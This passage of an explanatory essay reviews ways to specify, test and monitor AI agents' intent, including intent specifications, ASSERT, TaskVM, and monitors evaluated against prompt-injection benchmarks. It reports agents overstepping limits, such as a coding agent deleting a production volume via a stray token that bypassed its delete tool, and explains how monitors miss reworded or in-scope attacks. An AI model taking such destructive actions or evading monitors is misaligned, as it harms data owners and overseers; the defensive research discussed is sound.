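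MEG = max over models of E[ln *p*(action)] − ln(1/*n*)

where *p*(action) is the probability that the model gave to the action the agent took, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives the cheese a probability of 80 per cent, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

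A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The clumsy mouse scores somewhere in between, whereas under Tschantz and colleagues' definition a move away from the cheese isn't for the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is equally unlikely to happen by chance.

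MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents in a small grid, where each agent had to reach a goal square while wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. As they made the agents' moves more random, the scores fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal area. The agents still behaved optimally, but their scores for the goal they had been trained on fell, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when many policies would achieve it.

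The researchers then had an algorithm search for the goal that best predicted each agent's behaviour, and this score stayed high. They had set the goal of reaching any square in an area, but the algorithm found a narrower goal, reaching the squares in that area nearest the start. The agents went to those squares only because they were the closest. The goal that best predicted the behaviour was therefore the wrong one, even in a grid of 40 squares.

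The result also depends on what the goal is about. A system with no randomness always scores the maximum for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is the invented reward function again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The goal has to concern something the text affects, such as files or bank balances. Investigators who measure the wrong thing can miss a strong goal.

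### Whether the observer supplies the goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples involve goals that the agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese may as well wander about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good. The score is 0 in both cases, whatever the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since they treat the score as evidence and point out that an agent may have goals even when there is no evidence of them.

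Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can swap the cheese for something else, but they can only test for differences they have thought of, and one can always add another condition to a goal. Similarly, a coding agent that wants to fix a program and one that only wants to pass the tests may write the same code until they come across a faulty test.

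They also object that the measure considers only one agent. A mouse that moves away from the cheese while another mouse watches may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend treating everyone else as part of the environment, as long as the model assigns the right probabilities to their behaviour. That seems fair for pedestrians, whose habits researchers can study, but it works less well for attackers, who change their methods when the old ones stop working.

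Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. They have the same doubt about attempts to read goals from a model's internals. Instead, they would observe agents in realistic simulations, without assuming that the agents have goals. Someone would still have to judge which behaviour is dangerous. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that how people use agents will change, so a simulation can go out of date.

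Their conclusion is compatible with using such scores in security. People who agree on the environment, the candidate goals and what to measure should get about the same score, and a usable definition requires no more than that. They may still disagree about those choices, and the score can't show whether the choices were right.

Mark Burgess's promise theory gives the observer an even larger role. It describes systems as sets of independent agents that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. In *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation*, Burgess (2025) calls observers "the arbiters of intentionality" and says that we can assess only what an observer sees in a behaviour, whatever its originator intended. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) adds that observers use their own information to assess whether an agent has kept a promise, and defines intent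 as a persistent and coherent bias in behaviour. On this view, Crane and an engineer who saw only Railway's server logs could assess the same deletion differently without either being wrong. The theory describes this situation well but doesn't help a company decide whose assessment should count. Its definition of intent also fits repeated behaviour better than a single disaster, since one deletion isn't a persistent bias.

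### What a deployed agent supplies

The three methods that produce a verdict or a score need different things:

| | Planning audit | Intention quotient | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A model with probabilities | A model with probabilities | A model, or a place to run different policies |
| Candidate aims | A reward function for each purpose | One event, such as a collision | One goal, or a range of goals to search |
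| Access to the agent | A log of states and actions | Its policy | Its policy, or records of many complete runs |

A company that runs a language-model agent can usually supply the log. If it registers its workflows as Bhatnagar proposes, it also has one candidate purpose, although someone must still turn a description such as "summarise customer accounts" into a reward function.

The environment is a much bigger obstacle. The X-ray example has six states, and the model of the car and the pedestrian has about 120,000. Nobody could write out every state for an agent with a command line and internet access. A language model's next step also depends on the whole conversation so far, so the same state hardly ever occurs twice. An isolated test copy of the company's systems can partly replace a model of the environment, but it has to be accurate in the details that matter. PocketOS's copy would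 have had to reproduce Railway's account-wide tokens and the immediate deletion its API allowed.

The agent's policy is in the weights of its language model, and nobody can read the probability that it will delete a volume directly from those weights. The company can run the agent many times from the same starting point and count the deletions, but this takes many runs when deletions are rare. If the agent deletes the volume in one run out of 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one deletion.

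The intention quotient can also fail to distinguish a software agent's mistakes from sabotage. An agent with permission to delete a volume can do so at once or never do it, so *P*max is close to 1 and *P*min is close to 0. The agency is then about 1, and the quotient reduces to the probability that the agent deletes the volume. An agent that makes the same honest mistake on every run therefore scores 1, as a saboteur would. Excluding some policies from the comparison might help, but the result would then depend on which ones the investigators exclude.

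None of these methods is ready to block an action as it happens. Cano Córdoba and colleagues needed a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer to analyse the car's 21 scenarios, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The methods also have no known error rate for language-model agents. Tschantz and colleagues report no experiments, and the other two methods have been tried only on simulated cars and small grids.

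The planning audit seems the most practical of the three, because it works from a log and a narrow job such as paying invoices may need only a small model. It would be harder to use on a coding agent, which opens many files to find out whether they are relevant. Those reads look redundant in hindsight, so the model has to include the information the agent had when it opened each file. Where the audit works, it can give an investigator a short list of actions that did nothing for the registered purpose, but it can't identify the agent's aim.

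## How stated intent can serve design, testing and audit

The planning audit works only if somebody has written down what the agent's job was. Even when nobody needs to infer the agent's aim, a designer can use this record to check whether each restriction on the agent serves a purpose, a tester can turn the purpose into test cases, and after an accident a reviewer can find out which decision was wrong. Unlike a monitor, they don't have to judge an action before it runs. If the text is unclear, they can usually ask whoever wrote it.

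### Leveson's intent specifications

In *Intent specifications* (2000), Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a kind of specification meant to help people build software and later change it. In most specifications, each level describes what a system does and the next level down describes how. The reason for a decision often goes unrecorded, so a maintainer may remove a safety feature without knowing what it was for (Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl, *SpecTRM*). Engineers also sometimes leave obsolete functions in a design because they are afraid to touch them, and this has led to accidents (Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*).

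In an intent specification, each level contains the reasons for the level below it, and links connect every entry to related entries above and below. Engineers can follow the links down from a goal to the code, or up from a line of code to the goal it serves. Leveson's later book chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* stresses that an intent specification needs no information beyond what detailed specifications commonly contain, but organizes it so that people can find it.

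Navarro and colleagues apply the method to Tessellator, a robot for waterproofing and inspecting about 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. One entry requires the robot's base to stop before a laser scanner takes a position reading. An engineer trying to speed up the robot might delete that requirement. A note labelled "Intent" explains that the scanner's calculations can't correct for movement of the base.

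Another entry requires the robot to return to human control after any temporary shutdown, because only the operator can judge whether the hangar is free of obstacles. Stating this reason would give the engineers grounds to reconsider the rule if a future sensor could make that judgement reliably, which a bare instruction would not do.

Leveson and colleagues report that engineers used parts of their tools experimentally on a flight management system and on TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions. This is evidence that the method is practical on real projects, but it doesn't show how many errors the method prevents.

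### From a requirement to a tool restriction

*Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. The last column of this table applies them to an invented example of an agent like the one at PocketOS.

| Level | Contents | Entry for a staging agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Project management | Plans, status, safety plan | A named engineer reviews the agent's access every three months |
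| 1. System purpose | Goals, hazards, constraints, assumptions | The agent repairs staging and must not destroy data that customers rely on |
| 2. Design principles | How the design will meet the goals and constraints | The agent's belief about what a volume holds never decides whether to delete it |
| 3. Architecture | What each component does, seen from outside | The delete tool removes a volume only if the inventory lists it as staging. Otherwise it refuses and asks a person |
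| 4. Design | Detailed design of each component | The tool reads an inventory that the agent can't edit, and its token works only in staging |
| 5. Implementation | Code and hardware | The tool's code and the agent's list of tools |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, audits, error reports | Someone compares the inventory with the live systems every week and searches the agent's files for stray tokens |

The tool restriction is at level 3. A developer who finds it annoying can check level 2 to see that the restriction exists because the agent may be wrong about a volume, and level 1 to see who would be harmed if it is.

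Each level also has its own tests. At level 3, a tester asks the tool to delete one production volume and one staging volume, and checks that it refuses the first and deletes the second. At level 1, the tester runs the whole agent in an isolated copy of the systems. The copy contains a credential mismatch, a stand-in for the production volume and a powerful token in an unrelated file. The agent passes if it leaves the stand-in volume alone.

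The agent could fail this test even if the tool passes both of its own, because the stray token would let the agent bypass the tool and send a deletion request directly to the hosting company. This is roughly what happened to Crane. The design assumes that the delete tool is the agent's only way to delete a volume, and that assumption belongs at level 1. Leveson's chapter warns that safe designs often become unsafe when a later change violates an assumption of the original analysis. Saving the token in that file would be such a change, and the weekly search at level 6 is meant to find the token.

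After an accident, the same links help a reviewer decide what to repair. If level 1 never mentioned customer data, the requirement was incomplete. If the tool deleted a volume that the inventory listed as production, the code was faulty. If the inventory was wrong, the tool worked as designed, and better code wouldn't help. A log of the agent's actions might look much the same in all three cases.

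A recorded reason can also show that a rule is too narrow. PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands would have been easier to criticise if it had come with a reason, such as "so that the agent can't destroy anything we can't restore". Any reviewer who compared the two would have seen that git is only one way to destroy things. But somebody has to make that comparison, and according to Leveson's chapter, expert reviewers are likely to find most safety-related errors in specifications, while automated tools and formal proofs find fewer.

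### Microsoft's ASSERT

Someone also has to write the tests, and they go out of date as the product changes. At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, a free tool that generates tests from a written description of how an agent should behave. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the process, using a travel-planning agent as an example:

1. A language model expands the description into a detailed definition, and then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. For the travel agent, the forbidden behaviours include inventing flight prices and agreeing to a trip that exceeds the user's budget. People can edit the list before the next step.
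2. ASSERT generates test cases across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of task and the tools available. Some are ordinary requests and others are attacks.
3. It runs the agent on each case and records the tool calls and intermediate steps as well as the final answer.
4. A language model acts as judge. It marks each run as passed or flagged, and cites the rule and the step that justify the verdict.

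The citation serves a similar purpose to Leveson's links. It lets a developer who disagrees with a verdict see whether the fault is in the agent, the judge or the rule.

Microsoft tested ASSERT on five kinds of behaviour and three target models. Compared with a simpler in-house method, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way, which developers can't use to judge which model is better. These are internal results, and they don't show how ASSERT compares with tests that a good engineer writes by hand.

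In a second internal study, the judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, while the humans agreed with one another in about 90 per cent. These agreement rates don't measure how many violations a judge misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test runs break a rule. A judge that passes every run would agree with a perfect reviewer 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 violations.

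Microsoft cautions against relying on a single figure. In one demonstration with five scenarios, its travel agent broke policy in 60 per cent and refused too much in 40 per cent. A team that looked only at violations might make the agent stricter and worsen the refusals.

Microsoft says that a vague description still produces vague tests, that synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that passing the tests doesn't certify compliance. The tests also don't stop anything in production. ASSERT could have warned PocketOS before the deletion only if one of its test cases had included something like the stray token.

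### Contracts about what must be true at the end

Intent can also specify the end state a task should produce. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) give the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but the flight booking has to stay as it is. A list of steps doesn't express the requirement about the flight, because leaving the booking alone isn't a step.

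Their prototype, TaskVM, controls ordinary applications through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes. It represents a task as a contract with three parts: the desired state, the facts to preserve and the state that the applications currently show. The task is complete only if

*S*observed ⊨ *S*desired and *S*observed ⊨ *S*preserve

where ⊨ means "satisfies". An agent that moves the briefing and also rebooks the flight fails the second condition. An agent that reports success before the calendar has saved the change fails the first. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots, so the agent can't certify its own work.

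TaskVM also sorts actions by whether the user can undo them. Clearing a draft is reversible. Yang and colleagues call sending an announcement compensatable, because the user can't unsend it but can follow it with a correction. A completed payment is irreversible, and the interface marks it as such instead of offering an undo button that wouldn't work.

TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. All three used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A three-task lead could easily be due to chance. In another comparison, with 35 matched tasks and a different measure of success, TaskVM led by 5.7 percentage points, but the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound was a deficit of 8.6 points. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent in the main test. Its clearest advantage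 was in restoring the earlier state, which it did in 4 of 6 applicable trials. The other two agents failed to do so in all of theirs (3 and 5 trials).

Yang and colleagues then asked 37 people to supervise recorded runs through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat interface. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. But their interventions were equally successful with both interfaces, with 18 of 35 scored interventions having worked by the end of the task in each case. Yang and colleagues treat the tie as a check that the recordings didn't favour either interface. For a safety tool, this is still a mixed result, because people felt more in control without measurably exercising better control.

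The contract has a gap that better interfaces won't close. TaskVM checks only facts that someone has listed for preservation and that appear on a screen. A developer who asks for a staging repair may not think to list the production database. A check at the end of the job can detect that a volume is gone but can't restore it.

### A proposed layer for industrial systems

Different people may also write down goals that can't all be met. Pollard's layers allowed for such conflicts between the purposes of a user, a company and a developer, and they also occur in the physical operations of factories. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes plants where separate programs schedule production, manage energy and move vehicles. People set goals for these programs in ordinary terms, but the programs run on numerical settings,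 and the reasons behind the settings get lost. A program may keep working on an order after the customer has cancelled it, because nothing in its settings refers to the customer.

Their proposed layer would keep each goal on record while the plant runs:

Intention = ⟨*G*, *A*, *R*, *C*⟩

*G* is the goal, *A* is an outline of how to achieve it, *R* is the constraints and *C* is the circumstances in which the goal applies. A language model translates an operator's sentence into this form, using only terms from an ontology. The ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the plant's concepts and how they relate. Ordinary code then compares the new entry with those already active.

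In the one scenario tested, a scheduler registers a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that draws about 92 per cent of peak load. An energy manager registers a limit of 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The layer reports that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points and suggests delaying it until 17:00. It only advises, so a person or the program that owns the goal decides what to do.

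This work-in-progress proposal includes only one simulated conflict, which takes one subtraction to find once the two sentences are in numerical form. Conflicts between goals with no common numerical measure, such as finishing an urgent order and protecting a worn machine, would be harder to find. Markaj and colleagues also leave comparing each program's declared intention with its actions for later work, so their layer can find two incompatible plans before either starts but can't yet detect an agent that declares a compatible plan and then departs from it.

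They also plan to have the operator confirm that the translated goal is the one they meant, even when there is no conflict.

### When the text doesn't say what the person meant

That confirmation step responds to the main objection to all these records, which is that a specification, a test suite and a contract can be consistent with one another and still contain the same mistake about what somebody wanted.

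*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) distinguishes two problems with users' instructions. Some instructions authorise too much, such as "Read the file and follow its instructions", which gives the user's permission to any attacker who can edit the file. Others give too little detail. For example, "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change the database, so a checker has no basis for deciding whether to allow that change.

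Better language skills wouldn't supply information that the prompt leaves out. Wang and colleagues cite work by Malaviya and others (2025) in which the right answer to the same question depended on who was asking and why. Adding this context could change which of two models came out ahead. They also cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and others (2026) on software tasks with missing details, where letting the agent ask questions improved its success by up to 74 per cent. The experiments measured task completion, not safety, but they suggest that users often have the missing information and will supply it if asked.

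Microsoft's figures offer a rough measure for more carefully written text. They show human reviewers agreeing with one another about 90 per cent of the time. Some disagreements will come from inattention, but others presumably come from rules that reasonable people read differently.

The objection is less damaging to design and testing than to a runtime check. When two reviewers disagree about a test case, they have found an unclear rule, and they can rewrite it before the agent runs. A monitor applying the same unclear rule at runtime has to allow the action, block it or interrupt someone. However, reviewers can find an ambiguity only if a test case raises it, and comparing their answers won't reveal anything they both overlooked.

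### Inferring what users want, or asking them

Wang and colleagues compare two remedies. A system can use a language model to infer whether an action fits what the user wanted, or it can have users state what they want through policies, approvals and limits on what the agent may access. They argue that asking users is more fundamental, because intent originates with the user.

Their survey covers 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. The products include Claude Code, Cursor and Devin.

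| Method | Products that use it (of 21) | Papers on it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, networks and other resources | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 | 8 |
| Checking each action against the user's prompt | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the zero in the last row as a judgment based on experience. It may also reflect how new the method is, what it costs to run, or what companies choose to publish, since the survey relied on public documentation. Silverfort and Token Security sell comparisons with intent, but as separate security products. A control can also be widely used but weak, like Railway's token check, which was standard practice.

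Their argument about attacks is stronger. A language model that judges an agent's actions may read the same malicious text as the agent, and the text may mislead both. If the judge sees only a few structured fields, it is harder to attack but has less information. A rule such as "allow reading in the project folder" doesn't have this problem, because a program can apply it without interpreting anything. A judge has to guess at a great deal to decide whether reading the computer's list of user accounts is relevant to fixing a web application.

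But a rule like that provides certainty only about which files it covers. If the project folder contains a file of passwords, the rule lets the agent read it, even if the user forgot the file was there.

The survey's distinction between inferring and asking is also not clear-cut. Many products let users write policies in ordinary language, in a file that the agent reads. Only the agent's own interpretation enforces such a policy, and Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. The survey counts these files as human-stated policies, but the model still has to infer what they mean. Turning them into formal rules helps only partly. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model generated about 71 per cent of the rules it should have.

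They expect these limits to survive better models, since no model can produce information that isn't there. That is true of a preference the user has never expressed. But much of the missing context exists in a company's records or in earlier conversations, and a more capable agent could look it up. The PocketOS agent, for example, guessed about the volume when it might have checked. A more capable agent might also be better at recognising which gaps it can't fill and asking about them.

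### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts take up the user's attention. Wang and colleagues say that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of them, one for each file change, command or outside request. Reading 40 prompts carefully, at 15 seconds each, would take ten minutes, spread out while the user is trying to do something else. Users in this position tend to approve without reading, which is called approval fatigue.

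People describe this in coding agents more confidently than the direct evidence supports. Wang and colleagues ran no user study. They say that people click through more than 90 per cent of browser security warnings, but they cite a study of security analysts' views on alarms, so the figure is poor support. The general worry is still reasonable, and the Frontier Model Forum shares it. Nobody has established how quickly attention fades in this setting, or how many dangerous requests get through as a result.

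Products try to reduce interruptions with an "always allow" button, but each click also widens what the agent may do, often for longer than the task requires. Wang and colleagues found only two products that offer a way to narrow permissions again. They connect this widening of permissions with an incident in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during development work because its settings gave it access to production.

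They would prefer to ask users for fewer approvals. The research system RTBAS asks for confirmation only when an action looks risky, and they report that it stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests while reducing usefulness by 2 per cent. No product they surveyed had adopted it. Another system, AutoPermissions, predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy, and they suggest that such a model could draft policies for users to edit.

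However, a model can predict what users approve without predicting what they want. If tired users approve almost everything, it can score well by learning to do the same. This is Bhatia and Neuman's calibration problem again. Drafts are therefore safer than automatic decisions, as long as users do edit them.

Wang and colleagues also propose asking questions at the start, when the user is already thinking about the task. Before a staging repair, the agent could ask whether it may delete storage volumes. This would settle many ambiguities with one interruption. But an answer of "only in staging" might not have saved PocketOS's data, since the agent apparently mistook the volume for a staging one.

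A prompt just before the deletion would have been better timed, but its wording would have mattered a great deal. "Delete unused staging volume?" would have repeated the agent's mistake and encouraged Crane to approve. A prompt with facts from the hosting company, such as the volume's name, which services were using it and when they last wrote to it, would have given Crane a chance to see that the agent was wrong.

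## Whether comparing actions with stated intent catches misdirected agents

A person who approves a deletion checks it against what they wanted. A detector can make a similar check without interrupting anyone, by comparing a statement of purpose with a proposed command or the log of a finished run. A language model usually makes the comparison and returns a score, for example from 0 (clearly part of the task) to 1 (clearly not). If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert or blocks the action.

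Suppose a detector scores five runs by an agent that summarises customer accounts. The two misdirected runs get 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three, which are ordinary, get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches one misdirected run and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both misdirected runs without adding a false alarm.

Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misdirected run scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The two misdirected runs and three ordinary runs make six such pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three ordinary scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

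Two detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of attacks at the threshold a company would use. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's free security toolkit for agents, compares two versions of a small model that looks for typical attack phrases. The old version has an AUROC of 0.987 and the new one 0.980. But when each threshold is set so that only 1 per cent of harmless texts raise an alarm, the old version catches 21.2 per cent of attacks and the new one 97.5 per cent.

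### AlignmentCheck and Intent Profiles

LlamaFirewall also includes AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's whole series of actions with the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do realistic tasks while exposed to prompt injections meant to divert them. AlignmentCheck cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent, which means it flagged about one in ten of the runs that had gone well. On Meta's own benchmark, its false alarm rate was below 4 per cent.

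The user's request is a poor standard if the user is asking for something the agent isn't there to do. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, instead compare behaviour with a lasting description of the agent's job. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, call this an Intent Profile and build it from three sources:

- Organisational intent is the company's policies and legal obligations.
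- Role intent is the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does.
- Developer intent is the agent's instructions, tools and workflows.

When the sources conflict, the organisation outranks the role, and the role outranks the developer. A lower source can fill a gap but can't permit what a higher one forbids, which settles some of the conflicts Pollard's layers left open. A language model condenses the sources into a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. It needs to do this only once per agent, unless the policies or the configuration change.

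The profile is a detailed form of what Bhatnagar calls registered intent. It excludes the user's request because the user may be mistaken or malicious. A run preserves intent only if every step is consistent with the profile, and any inconsistent step counts as "intent drift".

### The test on AgentDojo

Copty and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, act as four AgentDojo agents that handled office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. This produced 10,536 usable runs. An attack succeeded in 2,480 of them and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 contained no attack. Four monitors, also running on GPT-4o, then scored the finished runs.

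| Monitor | What it compares the run with | AUROC | Attacks caught (threshold 0.5) | Alerts that were right (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | The user's request | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Agent configuration | The request and the agent's raw instructions | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | The request, as the authorised goal | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| Intent Profile | The request and the profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |

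The profile has the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck is far more precise at the threshold of 0.5, with roughly 100 false alarms to the profile's 730, as estimated from the percentages. That may only mean that 0.5 was a bad threshold for the profile, since the monitors' scores aren't on a common scale. Copty and colleagues report that the profile does particularly well when false alarms must be rare, but AlignmentCheck already catches 91 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 1.2 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement at that rate.

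AlignmentCheck's lower AUROC seems to come from the attacks it missed. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, most of those attacks must have scored below most of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Such low scores greatly reduce AUROC, but they would matter little to a company using the 0.5 threshold, because that threshold misses an attack whether it scores 0.4 or 0.1.

AgentDojo's labels come from fixed programs that check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether the money moved. This avoids the calibration paradox, because nobody has to ask users what they wanted. But the labels record the effect of the agent's actions, not its intention. If an agent obeys a planted instruction but mistypes the account number, the run is labeled *not* misdirected, and flagging it counts as a false alarm. Copty and colleagues' definition would class that run as intent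 drift, so some of the profile's 730 false alarms may have been correct.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work, because nearly all of the negative cases were failed attacks. Even a monitor that flagged none of the 97 harmless runs could have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. AgentDojo contains no case like the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent went wrong without an attacker.

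### How much the stated purpose adds

The profile improved on the agent's raw configuration by 0.052 in AUROC, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the statement of purpose. In this test, the profile also contained rules about which tool outputs to trust and where the details of a call may come from. Those rules target prompt injection directly and would help almost any agent, whatever its job. The comparison also can't measure what the user's request contributes, since every monitor received it.

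The purpose seems to matter more for requests that are harmless but outside the agent's job. Copty and colleagues built a benchmark of 887 requests to 35 invented agents, each labelled benign, out of scope, abusive (deliberately putting the agent to another use) or malicious. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a detector finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it names that class. Averaged over the four classes, F1 was 43 per cent for a model that saw only the request, 45 per cent for one that also saw the agent's policies and configuration, and 79 per cent with a profile made from those same documents. For out-of-scope requests alone, the profile raised F1 from 8 to 76 per cent.

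The profile contained no new facts, so this large gain came from organising the existing ones. Copty and colleagues fixed each label before a language model wrote the request, and when they reviewed 100 of the samples by hand, they found 98 labelled correctly. But they designed the test themselves and gave each agent a definite boundary, and companies rarely describe a job that clearly.

A separate test on the same benchmark measured protection rather than detection. A language model used the profile to rewrite or block the agent's input before the agent saw it. A second model simulated the agent's response, and a third judged whether the simulated agent refused unsuitable requests and fulfilled suitable ones. The profile-based tool scored 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for DataFilter, an existing tool that removes planted instructions, and 69 per cent for an unprotected agent. The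 two tools tied at 66 per cent on malicious requests. Almost all of the profile's advantage came from out-of-scope requests (85 against 67 per cent) and abusive ones (96 against 90 per cent).

### SentinelAgent's intent check

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, applies the comparison to chains in which one agent hands part of a job to another. The system enforces seven properties, six of them deterministic:

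- No agent passes on more authority than it received.
- The original policies apply at every step.
- Investigators can trace any action back to the person who authorised it.
- When the system detects a violation, it limits how far the damage can spread.
- Agents make only the calls on an approved list.
- Agents return only approved types of output.

The seventh property, intent preservation, is probabilistic. A keyword filter and a small language model judge whether each subtask contradicts the user's original goal.

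Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios set in US federal agencies, including 150 scenarios with attacks. The full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but the checks on calls and outputs did the same without the intent check. The intent check's only contribution was to stop some attacks earlier, before the agent received any authority. Similarly, in Zhu and Wang's scripted test, the system beneath their certificates already prevented every unsafe action.

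By itself, the standard version of the intent check caught 20 of the 150 attacks, or 13.3 per cent. After Patil trained it on 190 examples of government work, it caught 88.3 per cent of the malicious examples held back from training. The results for the 516 scenarios list the same 88.3 per cent, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 rounds to that percentage, so the figure was probably carried over from the held-back examples.

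In a separate test, the intent check alone caught 3 of 23 attacks reworded to evade it, or 13 per cent. According to Patil, the checks on calls and outputs also caught these attacks. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 32 per cent. The 13 per cent is a drop from the main test only if the trained version was used, because the standard version did no better than that on the main test.

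Patil acknowledges designing both the benchmark and the defence, and making each category of attack one that some check could catch. An attack would get through if it used an approved call, returned an approved type of output and had an innocent description, and the perfect score doesn't cover such attacks. For example, an agent allowed to look up records to decide who is eligible for benefits might use the same lookup to profile people by race or age. Intent checks are most needed for attacks like this and Bhatnagar's bulk export, which stay within the permitted operations.

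Patil also argues that any deterministic method for checking the intent of ordinary language will miss some attacks or raise some false alarms. Patil supports this with an analogy to Rice's theorem, which isn't presented as a proof, and with eight task descriptions that each fit both a proper and an improper purpose. For example, "Review historical decision patterns for consistency" could describe quality control or an attempt to work out how to get applications approved.

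The examples are convincing, but they have little to do with determinism. A probabilistic checker also has to give identical descriptions the same odds, much as Schneider's monitors must treat identical runs alike. More information might come from what the agent does next or, as Patil suggests, from its internal state.

### Labels from people

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to labelling intent itself. Its dataset contains 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, each labelled by three people. The labellers counted an action as aligned if the agent took it in order to serve the user's instruction, it had no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and it could reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Clumsy but genuine attempts still counted. The labellers agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement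 and 1 is complete agreement.

The labelers could read the instruction but could not know what the user intended, so the labels record what reasonable people think an instruction justifies. The labels are still a better test of misdirection than whether an attack achieved its goal, because they also cover unfinished attacks and the agent's own mistakes.

Two earlier detectors did badly, with only 47 to 61 per cent of their alerts correct, depending on the language model they used. Flagging every action would have been correct 44 per cent of the time, since that was the share of actions that were misaligned. Ning and colleagues' detector, DeAction, was correct in 73 to 90 per cent of its alerts and caught 63 to 86 per cent of the misaligned actions. It predicts what an action will do, checks this against the task and, if the action is misaligned, tells the agent what was wrong so that the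 agent can try again. In live tests with planted instructions, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60 to 6 per cent, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 42.9 to 40.7 per cent.

DeAction was best at detecting attacks, while misdirection without an attacker remained hard to detect. Real examples of such misdirection are too rare to collect in quantity, so the researchers created many artificially by inserting an unrelated goal, such as deleting a file, into a harmless run. An inserted goal may be easier to notice than a mistake that arises from the task itself, as the PocketOS deletion apparently did.

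### When misdirected actions are rare

These tests contain far more misdirected behaviour than ordinary work does. An attack succeeded in almost a quarter of the AgentDojo runs, and 29 per cent of Patil's scenarios were attacks. The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on this base rate. If *b* is the share of actions that are misdirected, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate on good actions, then

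share of alerts that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

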